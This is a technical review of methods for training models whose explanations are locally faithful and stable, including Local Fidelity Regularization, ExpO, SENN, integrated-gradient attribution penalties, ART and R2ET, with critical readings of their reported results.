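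The $l_1$ penalty is lower for the true effects than for (7, 0), but it is lowest for (0, 3.5), which is also false. For a given prediction, the penalty on the feature weights is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest absolute value. Both papers' formulas also penalise the intercept, but no small feature value multiplies it, so if every feature lies between −1 and 1, as often happens with standardised data, using the intercept alone gives an even smaller penalty. The network then minimises the penalty by setting every weight to zero and using the intercept as its prediction, which is the constant surrogate from the first section.

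Some researchers avoid the problem by making a weaker claim for the weights. *SIC* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classification, uses B-cos networks, which also compute their output as an input-dependent linear function. It treats the weights as fixed when explaining an image, while acknowledging that they vary between images. The weights then only divide up the output, without predicting anything. The weights (7, 0) divide an output of 14 into 14 and 0, while the true effects divide it into 2 and 12. Both divisions are exact, so exactness alone cannot determine which is right. B-cos networks restrict the choice through their architecture, whereas a mesomorphic network has only the $l_1$ penalty.

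The distinction is easy to overlook. *ECG-IMN* (2026), which applies mesomorphic networks to heart recordings, describes the original networks' weights as faithful local explanations. Hammer, Thambawita and Halvorsen co-wrote both *ECG-IMN* and the paper that showed a few months later how unfaithful these weights can be.

### Local Fidelity Regularization

The remedy that Hammer and colleagues propose is to test each set of weights on nearby points during training. For a training point $x_i$, which they call the anchor, Local Fidelity Regularization (LFR) works as follows:

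1. Pick a nearby training point $x'$ of the same class, or with a similar target value.
2. Create a synthetic neighbour somewhere on the line between them, $\tilde{x} = x_i + \alpha(x' - x_i)$, with $\alpha$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Forecast the output at $\tilde{x}$ using the anchor's intercept and weights, which gives $w_0(x_i) + \sum_j w_j(x_i)\,\tilde{x}_j$.
4. Run the full network on $\tilde{x}$, which produces new weights and the model's actual output $f(\tilde{x})$.
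5. Repeat this for $K$ neighbours and average the squared gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LFR}}(x_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(\tilde{x}_k) - w_0(x_i) - \sum_j w_j(x_i)\,\tilde{x}_{kj}\Big)^2$$

The interpolation comes from SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples to rare classes. If the anchor is (2, 4) and the synthetic neighbour is (3, 4), the squared gap is 0 for the true effects, 36 for (7, 0) and 1 for (0, 3.5), as follows from the last column of the table.

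One neighbour is not enough to identify the weights, and neither are several in the same direction. If all the neighbours lay in the direction (1, 1) from the input, the weights (4, 0) with an intercept of 6 would predict them all correctly. Neighbours line up this way when two features always rise and fall together in the data, because interpolated points follow the same pattern.

This penalty measures the neighbourhood fidelity of the network's own explanation. ExpO-Fidelity fits a new line at each step and measures its error, whereas LFR needs no regression. LFR's line must also pass through the model's output at the anchor. The network can reduce the penalty by correcting the weights it outputs or by becoming more nearly linear, and generally has to do both.

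When neighbours are chosen from the same class, a rejected loan applicant's synthetic neighbours lie between that applicant and other rejected applicants. The applicant wants a forecast that stays accurate up to the point of approval, but LFR does little to enforce accuracy in that direction.

Hammer and colleagues also considered penalising the squared distance between the weights and the gradient, which is essentially SENN's penalty. They give two reasons against it. First, a flexible network's gradient can reflect tiny fluctuations instead of the broader trend, as with the rippled function in the first section. Second, the penalty uses considerably more memory and time, because adjusting the parameters to change $\nabla_x f$ requires differentiating through the backward pass that computes it (double backpropagation). LFR needs only the network's ordinary outputs at $K$ extra points.

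Both reasons are plausible, but Hammer and colleagues did not train a network with the gradient penalty for comparison. They also don't mention that mesomorphic networks have a free intercept, which may be the more important difference. With a free intercept, the gradient penalty could be zero for any smooth function. For the parabola with the weight $2x$ and the intercept $-x^2$, LFR's squared gap at distance $d$ from the anchor is $d^4$, so LFR would still flatten the curve.

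### Recovering known effects

To test whether LFR recovers true effects, Hammer and colleagues generated data from $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ plus a little noise. The true effect of $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$ and that of $x_2$ is $1 + x_1$, so a correct explanation must change from point to point. They trained on 2,000 points and examined the weights at one test point, $(-0.095, -0.333)$. The table gives their results for a plain multilayer network and the prediction the weights imply.

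| | True value | Without LFR | With LFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Prediction at this point | 0.604 | 0.590 | 0.601 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 (noise alone) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Without LFR, the network predicts well, but its explanation assigns no importance to either feature. The $l_1$ penalty causes this because, at this point, raising the prediction by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty if done through the intercept, 0.3 through $x_2$ and more than 1 through $x_1$. The total penalty is 2.54 for the true values and 0.61 for the network's degenerate solution.

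All the networks in this test used an $l_1$ penalty, because the smallest penalty weight Hammer and colleagues tried was 0.01. A network without the penalty might have produced better weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem the penalty created or how much of it LFR solves.

A larger network, TabResNet, gave much closer weights even without LFR, at 0.488 and 0.702. LFR moved them to 0.567 and 0.904 and cut the prediction error from 0.0444 to 0.0244, still twice the error of the plain network. These results come from one test point and one random seed.

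XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets with known feature effects, provides a broader test. Kadra and colleagues used it to compare nine methods on five measures and three datasets. Their original mesomorphic network tied for the most wins, with seven out of 15. Five of those wins came from the dataset where the true function is linear. On the non-linear and piecewise datasets, the network won only on infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the model's response to a change in its input.

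Hammer and colleagues divided infidelity by the variance of the changes and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. For the ranking measures in the table, higher values are better. Faithfulness measures whether removing features affects the output in line with their scores, and Shapley correlation compares the scores with the values SHAP estimates.

| Dataset | Measure | LIME, ordinary network | Mesomorphic, no LFR | Mesomorphic, LFR |
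|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Scaled infidelity (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| | Shapley correlation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Non-linear | Scaled infidelity (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | Shapley correlation | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Piecewise | Scaled infidelity (lower is better) | 3.20 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
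| | Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | Shapley correlation | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

LFR reduced infidelity by 70% on the non-linear data and by 97% on the piecewise data. The ranking measures mostly did not improve, except for Shapley correlation on the piecewise data, which rose from 0.34 to 0.81, about the same as LIME's. Monotonicity, another ranking measure, fell slightly on both harder datasets. This probably means little, since randomly chosen importance scores did better on monotonicity than any real method on two of the three datasets.

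Scaled infidelity is close to what LFR minimises during training, so a large improvement is unsurprising. The comparison with LIME is also uneven, because LIME explained an ordinary network that was not trained to be locally linear, while LFR's weights explained one that was. Running LIME on the LFR network would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the smoother model.

The table uses TabResNet, and the piecewise result depends heavily on that choice. With three other kinds of network, LFR reduced infidelity on the piecewise data from 4.47 to 3.45, from 3.12 to 2.34 and from 19.11 to 3.61. Even the lowest of these is 18 times the 0.13 that TabResNet reached.

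### Accuracy on real data

Hammer and colleagues then compared predictive performance on seven datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They chose datasets on which standard methods do relatively badly and left out the largest because of the computation required. The table gives AUROC, which earlier sections call AUC.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | CatBoost | Mesomorphic, no LFR | Mesomorphic, LFR |
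|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| KC1 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood Transfusion | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Australian | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Christine | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

LFR raised the average from 0.808 to 0.818. It helped on five datasets and hurt on two, credit-g and Christine. The paper reports no margins of error, and several differences are small enough to be noise.

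The penalty's weight $\gamma$ was part of the trouble on Christine, which has 1,636 features. Hammer and colleagues choose $\gamma$ by maximising the average of two numbers on validation data. One is predictive performance. The other compares infidelity $\mathcal{I}$ with and without the penalty:

$$R_{\mathcal{F}} = \frac{\mathcal{I}(0)}{\mathcal{I}(\gamma) + \mathcal{I}(0)}$$

The score is 0.5 if the penalty makes no difference and 1 if it removes all the infidelity. Scores were typically 0.98 to 0.99, so the penalty reduced infidelity to between 1% and 2% of its original level. On Christine and Fabert, this procedure selected $\gamma = 20$, although models trained with a much smaller value, such as 0.5, predicted noticeably better on the test data.

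Logistic regression averaged 0.820, slightly above the LFR network. It did better on three of the datasets, worse on three and the same on credit-g. Its coefficients are the exact slopes of the logit and are the same at every input. On these datasets, therefore, someone who wants reliable coefficients has little reason to use the network. The network would be justified only on data where a linear model predicts much worse. An earlier study by Kadra and colleagues suggests that such data are common, because mesomorphic networks significantly outperformed logistic regression on its 35 datasets. Nobody has reported how LFR performs across that whole collection.

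### ExpO against self-explaining networks

ExpO can train any differentiable model, while SENN requires a particular structure. Plumb and colleagues tested whether SENN's structure is worth having on a breast cancer dataset, over ten trials. They trained one ExpO model for the best accuracy and another with a penalty heavy enough to lower its accuracy to about SENN's. Errors in the table are for predicted probabilities, and lower is better in both columns.

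| Model | Source of the explanation | Neighbourhood fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | LIME | 0.1 | 0.0024 |
| ExpO, heavier penalty | LIME | 0.0035 | 0.000024 |
| SENN | LIME | 0.013 | 0.00075 |
| SENN | Its own weights | 0.000031 | 0.0021 |

The accurate ExpO model made far fewer mistakes than SENN, but LIME explained it much less well. With the heavier penalty, ExpO matched SENN's accuracy and LIME explained it better than SENN. MAPLE's errors followed the same order, at 0.039 for the accurate ExpO model, 0.014 for SENN and 0.0014 for ExpO with the heavier penalty. Plumb and colleagues conclude that ExpO is more effective than SENN at improving post-hoc explanations.

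MAPLE's error of 0.039 on the accurate model is a mean squared error. Its square root is 0.20, so a typical forecast is wrong by about 20 percentage points, which is a lot for a patient's probability of cancer. The equivalent figure is 12 points for SENN and 4 for the heavily penalised ExpO model. They also describe MAPLE's error as about 4% of the predicted probability, and probably acceptable, but that treats the squared error as if it were in probability units.

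A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Plumb and colleagues objected to the whole comparison, writing that "Nobody should apply LIME to SENNs" because a SENN supplies its own explanation, whose accuracy is perfect by definition. The claim of perfect accuracy is too strong. A SENN's weights always reproduce the prediction at the input itself, but so did (7, 0), and only a test on neighbouring inputs can show how well the weights predict the model's output there.

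The reviewer was right about LIME, though, and the last row of the table supports the objection. When Plumb and colleagues let SENN explain itself, its neighbourhood error was about 400 times smaller than LIME's error on the same model. An accurate local rule therefore existed, and LIME's error on SENN came more from LIME than from SENN, perhaps because LIME's default neighbourhood is wider than the one used for scoring.

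SENN's own weights have a fidelity error about 110 times lower than LIME's explanations of the heavily penalised ExpO model, but their instability is about 90 times higher. Plumb and colleagues nonetheless call the two sets of scores "generally comparable". A user who needs an accurate forecast for one patient would prefer SENN's weights, but might prefer ExpO with LIME for comparing similar patients.

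The two papers also report different accuracies for SENN on handwritten digits. In their workshop version, Plumb and colleagues reported roughly 97% for SENN and 99% for ExpO, and attributed the gap to SENN's structure. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported at least 98.7% for SENN at every penalty weight they tried, so the structure probably reduces accuracy less than that comparison suggests.

### Fitting the coefficients when a query arrives

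A network that outputs its weights directly needs a penalty because a single prediction can't determine them. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) avoids the penalty by fitting the weights to many rows of data at once. It uses a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that predicts from labelled examples without further training. The method first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions over the whole dataset. For each new query, it then retrieves the training rows whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to the query's, and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first leaves on those rows. It adds the two sets of coefficients together to make the prediction.

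This procedure is unlikely to produce weights like (7, 0), since they would fit the query but miss the retrieved rows. Across 386 classification evaluations, the method was on average only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

However, the method does not force the coefficients to equal the slopes of the final prediction. If the loan applicant's income changes, the method may retrieve different rows and fit different coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the feature contributions do not explain how each feature affects which rows are retrieved. SENN's penalty measures this same indirect effect, but this method has no penalty to limit it.

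## Penalising instability in outputs and in attributions

Fidelity is a sensible measure for features that people can reason about, such as income. Few people want to know how slightly brightening one pixel would change a prediction, so an explanation of an image usually only shows which regions influenced the prediction. For such inputs, Plumb and colleagues measure stability instead and train the model with a different penalty, ExpO-Stability.

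### A penalty on changes in the output

ExpO-Stability draws $m$ neighbours of $x$, runs the model on each, and adds the mean squared change in the output to the loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(x'_j) - f(x)\right)^2$$

The method does not fit a line or compute a saliency map, so it requires only $m$ extra runs of the network. Zheng and colleagues had used a similar procedure in 2016 to make image classifiers robust to small perturbations.

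This formula contains no explanation, despite the method's name. A straight line, $f(x) = ax$, has perfect fidelity and stability at any slope, but moving from $x$ to $x + \varepsilon$ changes the output by $a\varepsilon$, so the expected penalty is $a^2\sigma^2$. With $a = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the expected penalty is 2.25.

For normally distributed neighbours, the expected penalty splits exactly into three parts. If $g$ is the best-fitting line at $x$ and $\beta$ is its slope, then

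$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x') - f(x))^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x') - g(x'))^2\right] + \sigma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + (g(x) - f(x))^2$$

The outer terms are the line's neighbourhood fidelity and point fidelity. The middle term penalises steepness and is often by far the largest. The table applies the formula to functions from earlier sections, with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Model and input | Fidelity error of best line | Mean squared change in gradient | Expected ExpO-Stability penalty |
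|---|---|---|---|
| 3x, anywhere | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| x², at x = 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.19 |
| x², at x = 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 9.19 |
| 0.1 sin(20x), at x = 0 | 0.005 | 6 | 0.005 |

The ripple in the last row has the least stable gradient and the smallest penalty. The parabola is equally hard to explain at both inputs, yet its penalty is about 49 times higher at $x = 3$, where it is steep.

In regression, this penalty competes directly with accuracy, because a model needs slopes to follow the data. But a classifier can be almost flat around every training image and change only in the empty space between classes, so it can have both a very low penalty and high accuracy.

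### How much of the improvement is scale

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO-Stability on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For both training and testing, they formed each image's neighbourhood by adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel. A convolutional network reached 99% accuracy both with and without the penalty, but the penalty reduced the instability of its saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008.

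That is a factor of 8,675, but the stability metric depends on the scale of the gradients. If someone divided all of a network's class scores by 93, every gradient would shrink by the same factor and the squared changes would shrink by about 8,650. The highest-scoring class would stay the same for every image, so accuracy would not change. A saliency map rescaled for display would look exactly as before. In principle, then, shrinking alone could produce almost the whole improvement without making any map more consistent. (The workshop version by Plumb and colleagues describes the same two figures as average distances, not squared ones, in which case the gradients would have to shrink by the full 8,675.)

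The penalty also rewards shrinking, through the term $\sigma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. The prediction loss partly counteracts this, because it favours confident predictions and small scores give uncertain ones. But if the maps show gradients of the predicted probability, high confidence can also make those gradients small. For two classes, the slope of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the score, a factor of 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$.

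There is some evidence that the maps did improve. Plumb and colleagues show examples in which the penalised network's maps concentrate on the presence or absence of particular pen strokes, which a change of scale alone could not have caused. But they do not report the size of the gradients before and after, so readers cannot tell how much of the 8,675 reflects a real improvement. The regression results are less exposed to this problem because the targets fix the scale of the model's output.

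Scale-free measures avoid this problem because they do not change when all the attributions shrink together. The simplest is top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ most important features that are still among the top $k$ after the input changes. Another is Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs whose order stays the same minus the share whose order reverses. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Most work on worst-case stability uses these two measures.

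### Integrated gradients

The worst-case methods penalise changes in the explanation itself, and several of them use integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. An ordinary saliency map uses the gradient at one point, so it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a lending model adds 0.01 to the score for each £1,000 of income up to £40,000 and nothing above that. For an applicant who earns £45,000, the gradient for income is zero, although income has contributed 0.40 to the score.

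Integrated gradients (IG) instead add up the slopes along a path from a baseline $x$, such as zero income or a black image, to the input $x'$. On a straight path, feature $i$ receives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x'_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + t(x' - x)\big)\,dt$$

For the applicant above, this gives income its full 0.40. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points on the line. The attributions always add up to $f(x') - f(x)$, a property called completeness.

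### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, apply this idea to the path between a training image and its neighbour. They take the prediction loss $\ell$ as the function to explain, with the correct label held fixed, and train the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\epsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')\big)\right]$$

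where $N(x, \epsilon)$ contains all images within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and $s$ measures the size of the attribution vector. The link with stability is that path integrals add up. If the path from the baseline to $x'$ passes through $x$, the attribution at $x'$ equals the attribution at $x$ plus $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$, so a small $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ means that little has changed. The maps that people look at normally follow a straight line from the baseline to each image, so the penalty controls a close relative of the quantity that matters.

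Each training step has two stages:

1. **Inner maximisation.** Starting from a random point near $x$, the algorithm repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases $s$, returning it to the permitted neighbourhood whenever it leaves. On MNIST it takes 40 such steps, each with a 10-point approximation of the integral.
2. **Outer minimisation.** It holds the resulting image $x^*$ fixed and takes one gradient step on the network's parameters, now approximating the integral with 50 points.

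Like SENN's gradient penalty, both stages need second derivatives. The inner search alone involves about 400 gradient evaluations for each image.

The penalty's effect depends on the choice of $s$. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that two older training methods are special cases. If $s$ adds up the attributions and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty equals $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$ by completeness. The objective is then the worst loss in the neighbourhood, which is standard adversarial training as Madry and colleagues defined it. Using the sum controls explanations only weakly because opposite changes cancel. For example, attributions of +5 and −5 add up to zero, even though both features have changed a lot.

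In the other special case, $s$ adds up absolute values and the integral uses only its starting point. The worst case over a box of radius $\epsilon$ is then $\epsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_1$, an ordinary penalty on the input gradient. So adversarial training and gradient penalties both partly protect explanations, which helps explain why they do well in the experiments below.

For a one-layer classifier such as logistic regression, using the sum or the sum of absolute values makes no difference. With $\lambda = 1$, a box-shaped neighbourhood and a loss $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ is convex and non-decreasing and $y$ is 1 or −1, both versions give

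$$g\left(-y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\right)$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues take this to show that robust prediction and robust interpretation coincide for linear classifiers. The formula also shows that the method, like ExpO-Stability, penalises steepness. The score $w^\top x$ has the same slopes at every input, but training still shrinks the weights $w$. Shrinking them is reasonable for integrated gradients, which multiply slopes by feature values and so vary with the input even when the slopes are constant, but it is unnecessary if the explanation is a list of coefficients.

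### What the attribution penalty achieved

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested two versions. IG-NORM uses the sum of absolute values. IG-SUM-NORM maximises the loss plus a multiple of that sum, so it combines adversarial training with the attribution penalty. They used four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower).

They tested the trained networks with an attack by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, which searches for a barely visible change that disrupts the attribution map but keeps the predicted class the same. Each cell in the table gives the top-$k$ overlap after the attack, with ordinary test accuracy in brackets. The value of $k$ is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

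| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6% (99.2%) | 62.6% (98.4%) | 71.4% (98.7%) | 72.5% (98.3%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% (90.9%) | 46.1% (85.7%) | 59.2% (85.1%) | 72.1% (85.4%) |
| GTSRB | 54.2% (98.6%) | 68.9% (97.6%) | 74.8% (97.0%) | 74.0% (95.7%) |
| Flower | 8.1% (86.8%) | 55.9% (83.8%) | 64.7% (85.3%) | 66.3% (82.4%) |

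Adversarial training, which has no explicit penalty on attributions, accounts for most of the improvement on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Fashion-MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM adds another 26 points. Accuracy falls by less than one point on MNIST and by five to six on Fashion-MNIST. The largest drop on Flower, from 86.8% to 82.4%, amounts to six images, because the test set has only 136.

IG-SUM-NORM is consistently better than adversarial training in attribution robustness, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower Kendall's tau than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778). The paper's description of its models as consistently better is therefore not quite true of IG-NORM.

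Training also failed to make the penalty small. At the end of training with IG-NORM on MNIST, the prediction loss was typically about 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives are numerically unstable, and report that training was more erratic in deeper networks. Their results may therefore understate what the objective could do with a better optimiser.

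### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, start from an observation about adversarially trained networks, whose input gradients tend to look like the image. Their method, ART, trains for this resemblance directly. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score. By the triangle inequality, for any perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$,

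$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \le 2\max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert \le \epsilon}\lVert g(x+\delta') - (x+\delta')\rVert + \epsilon$$

If the gradient stays close to the image, it can't change much more than the image does.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't justify choosing the image as the target. Any target that changes slowly would work, and one that never changes, such as a blank map, would remove the final $\epsilon$. The choice of the image is based instead on the observation about adversarially trained networks. Perfect alignment also doesn't make a model locally linear. For example, the function $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$ has a gradient equal to $x$, but it is a parabola in every direction.

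The training loss measures alignment by the cosine distance $d$, which is 0 when the gradient and the image point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. It compares the gradient of the correct class $y$ with that of its strongest rival $i^*$:

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\left(1 + \exp\big(d(g^{y}, x) - d(g^{i^*}, x)\big)\right)$$

If both gradients are equally far from the image, the loss is 0.69. If the correct class's gradient is at a distance of 0.5 and the rival's is at a distance of 1, the loss falls to 0.47. At each training step, the algorithm perturbs the image in three small moves that raise $L_{\text{attr}}$, then updates the network on the perturbed image using the prediction loss plus half of $L_{\text{attr}}$. Standard ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. ART therefore replaces the ReLU with a smooth approximation, the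 softplus, when it computes $L_{\text{attr}}$.

Cosine distance ignores scale, so a model can't reduce it by shrinking every gradient. But it also loses the link with the bound, which concerns ordinary distances. The gradient of $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, the function from the previous section, points along $x$, so the cosine distance between the two is zero even near the origin, where the gradient turns sharply. This should matter less for images, since a slight perturbation hardly changes the direction of a long vector of pixels.

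Singh and colleagues used the same attack as Chen, Wu and colleagues, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 levels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes. The cells again give top-k overlap and accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% (95.3%) | 69.0% (87.3%) | 92.9% (89.8%) |
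| SVHN | 60.4% (95.7%) | 39.7% (92.8%) | 61.4% (95.5%) |
| GTSRB | 68.7% (99.4%) | 86.1% (98.4%) | 92.0% (98.5%) |
| Flower | 38.2% (93.9%) | 80.8% (92.6%) | 79.8% (93.2%) |

ART does best on CIFAR-10, but it lowers accuracy there by 5.4 points, compared with one point or less on the other three datasets. On SVHN, overlap improves by only one point, although Kendall's tau rises from 0.57 to 0.73. SVHN is also the only dataset where adversarial training makes the maps much less stable, so adversarial training does not always improve explanations.

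Singh and colleagues report a new state of the art on several datasets, by margins of about 6 to 18 points. For GTSRB and Flower, they took the IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM figures from the earlier paper, which used a much smaller network. The network makes a large difference. On Flower, ordinary training gives an overlap of 38% in the new experiments and 8% in the old ones, and adversarial training gives 81% and 56%. Plain adversarial training on the larger network even beats both attribution penalties on the smaller one. These figures therefore don't show whether ART is better than IG-SUM-NORM on the same network.

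The comparison with adversarial training uses the same networks. ART keeps its advantage on CIFAR-10 under a harder, targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to make an image's attribution map look like that of a different image. The overlap with the original map was 71% for ART and 32% for adversarial training. ART also helped when plain saliency maps replaced integrated gradients, raising overlap from 14% with ordinary training to 76%.

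ART's predictions were less stable than its attribution maps. When the attack targeted the prediction instead of the map, ART's accuracy on Flower fell to 33%, compared with 70% for adversarial training. By completeness, a prediction can't change by more than the total change in its attributions. But overlap and rank correlation ignore the size of the attributions, so high scores on them don't guarantee a stable prediction.

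ART's gradients trace the outlines of objects well. On a dataset of birds, Singh and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted area and checked whether the box matched the bird's position. The share of correct boxes rose from 50% to 83%, while classification accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. This is useful for locating objects, but a map's resemblance to the image is weaker evidence than usual that the explanation is right, because the network was trained to produce that resemblance.

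### Protecting only the order of the top features

People usually look at the few most important features, and an ordinary distance between two attribution maps can fail to show whether those features have changed. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. One version's map is at a distance of 0.10 from the original map and shares 92% of the original map's top 50 pixels, while the other's is closer, at 0.07, but shares only 36%.

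Their method, R2ET, is based on the gap between two features' attributions, $h(x, i, j) = e_i(x) - e_j(x)$, where feature $i$ ranks above feature $j$. They define the thickness of this ranking as the probability that the gap stays non-negative between $x$ and a random neighbour. A yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the average gap, and then replace that with an approximate lower bound that depends only on $x$:

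$$h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert H_i(x) - H_j(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $H_i$ is the rate at which feature $i$'s attribution changes as the input moves. The bound is reliable only if these rates stay roughly constant over the neighbourhood.

A ranking can therefore become safer in two ways. Suppose the features in second and third place have slopes of 0.3 and 0.2, and the difference between them can change by at most 0.4 per unit of distance. Their order is then safe within a distance of 0.25. Doubling the gap makes it safe within 0.5, and so does halving the rate of change. R2ET's training objective does both:

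$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \le k}\sum_{j > k} h(x,i,j)\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H(x)\rVert_2\right]$$

The method widens the gaps between the top $k$ features and all the others and reduces the input curvature. It does not need to search for a worst-case neighbour. The order within the top $k$ can still change.

The gap term also has a scale problem, in the opposite direction from ExpO-Stability's. Making the model steeper widens every gap without changing how easily the order reverses. This doesn't improve the evaluation score, which is based on top-k overlap.

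Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET on three tabular datasets, two image datasets and two brain-network datasets, BP and ADHD. Their attack is meant to close the gaps directly without changing the predicted class. The table gives top-$k$ overlap after this attack, with $k = 8$ for the tabular data and 50 for the rest.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Curvature term only | Gap term only | Both (R2ET) |
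|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 80.4% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 71.6% |
| BP | 69.4% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% |

On the tabular data, the gap term produces the gain in stability, and the curvature term used alone slightly reduces stability. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that with few features, widening the gaps easily preserves the ranking, while reducing the curvature also narrows the gaps. On CIFAR-10 and BP, the curvature term alone does better than the full method, although the BP network trained this way had a clean AUC about four points lower than that of one R2ET variant. ADHD is the only dataset where the combination is clearly better than either term alone.

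Replacing the ReLU with the softplus, without any penalty, is a much simpler change that competes strongly on tabular data. It gave overlaps of 97.4% on Adult, 95.4% on Bank and 99.5% on COMPAS, but did little for images and slightly worsened the result on ADHD.

The researchers chose models with similarly high AUC, so the table compares stability at roughly equal predictive performance and does not show how much performance each method would lose if trained for more stability. They also checked whether the explanations remained faithful. On MNIST, removing the top 18% of pixels changed R2ET's prediction, compared with 37% for the ordinary network, so R2ET's highest-ranked pixels mattered more. On Adult and COMPAS, the same measure got worse.

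R2ET can also adjust an already trained model instead of training a new one. In at most ten more passes through the data, the gap term alone raised overlap to 100% on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS. The procedure stops if the feature ranking drifts far from the original model's or if AUC falls considerably. This partly answers the earlier objection that explanations of a retrained model reveal little about the original.

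### Average-case and worst-case stability

ExpO-Stability uses and is tested on random neighbours, whereas the attribution penalties and their tests use neighbours found by a search algorithm. The two kinds of neighbour can give very different results when there are many features.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and the model curves in only one direction, where its second derivative is $c$. A random step of length $r$ typically moves only $r/\sqrt{784} = r/28$ in that direction, so the mean squared change in the gradient is $c^2r^2/784$. An attacker can take the whole step in the curved direction, which makes the squared change $c^2r^2$, or 784 times the average. If the model curved equally in every direction, the two figures would be the same. A small average change therefore doesn't rule out a large worst-case change, and Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that ExpO does not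 address adversarial attacks on explanations.

The appropriate measure depends on the threat. Average stability is enough if the aim is for similar images to have similar maps despite ordinary camera noise. Worst-case stability matters if someone might alter an input to hide what the model relied on, for instance by making the map of a medical scan highlight healthy tissue.

A worst-case score reflects only the worst neighbour that a particular attack found, so a weak attack can make explanations look more robust than they are. For the ordinary network on the ADHD data, an attack that maximised the squared distance between maps left 81% of the top features in place, while the attack on the ranking left 45.5%. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that even repeated runs of one attack gave different results, so they ran it three times on each image and kept the lowest correlation.

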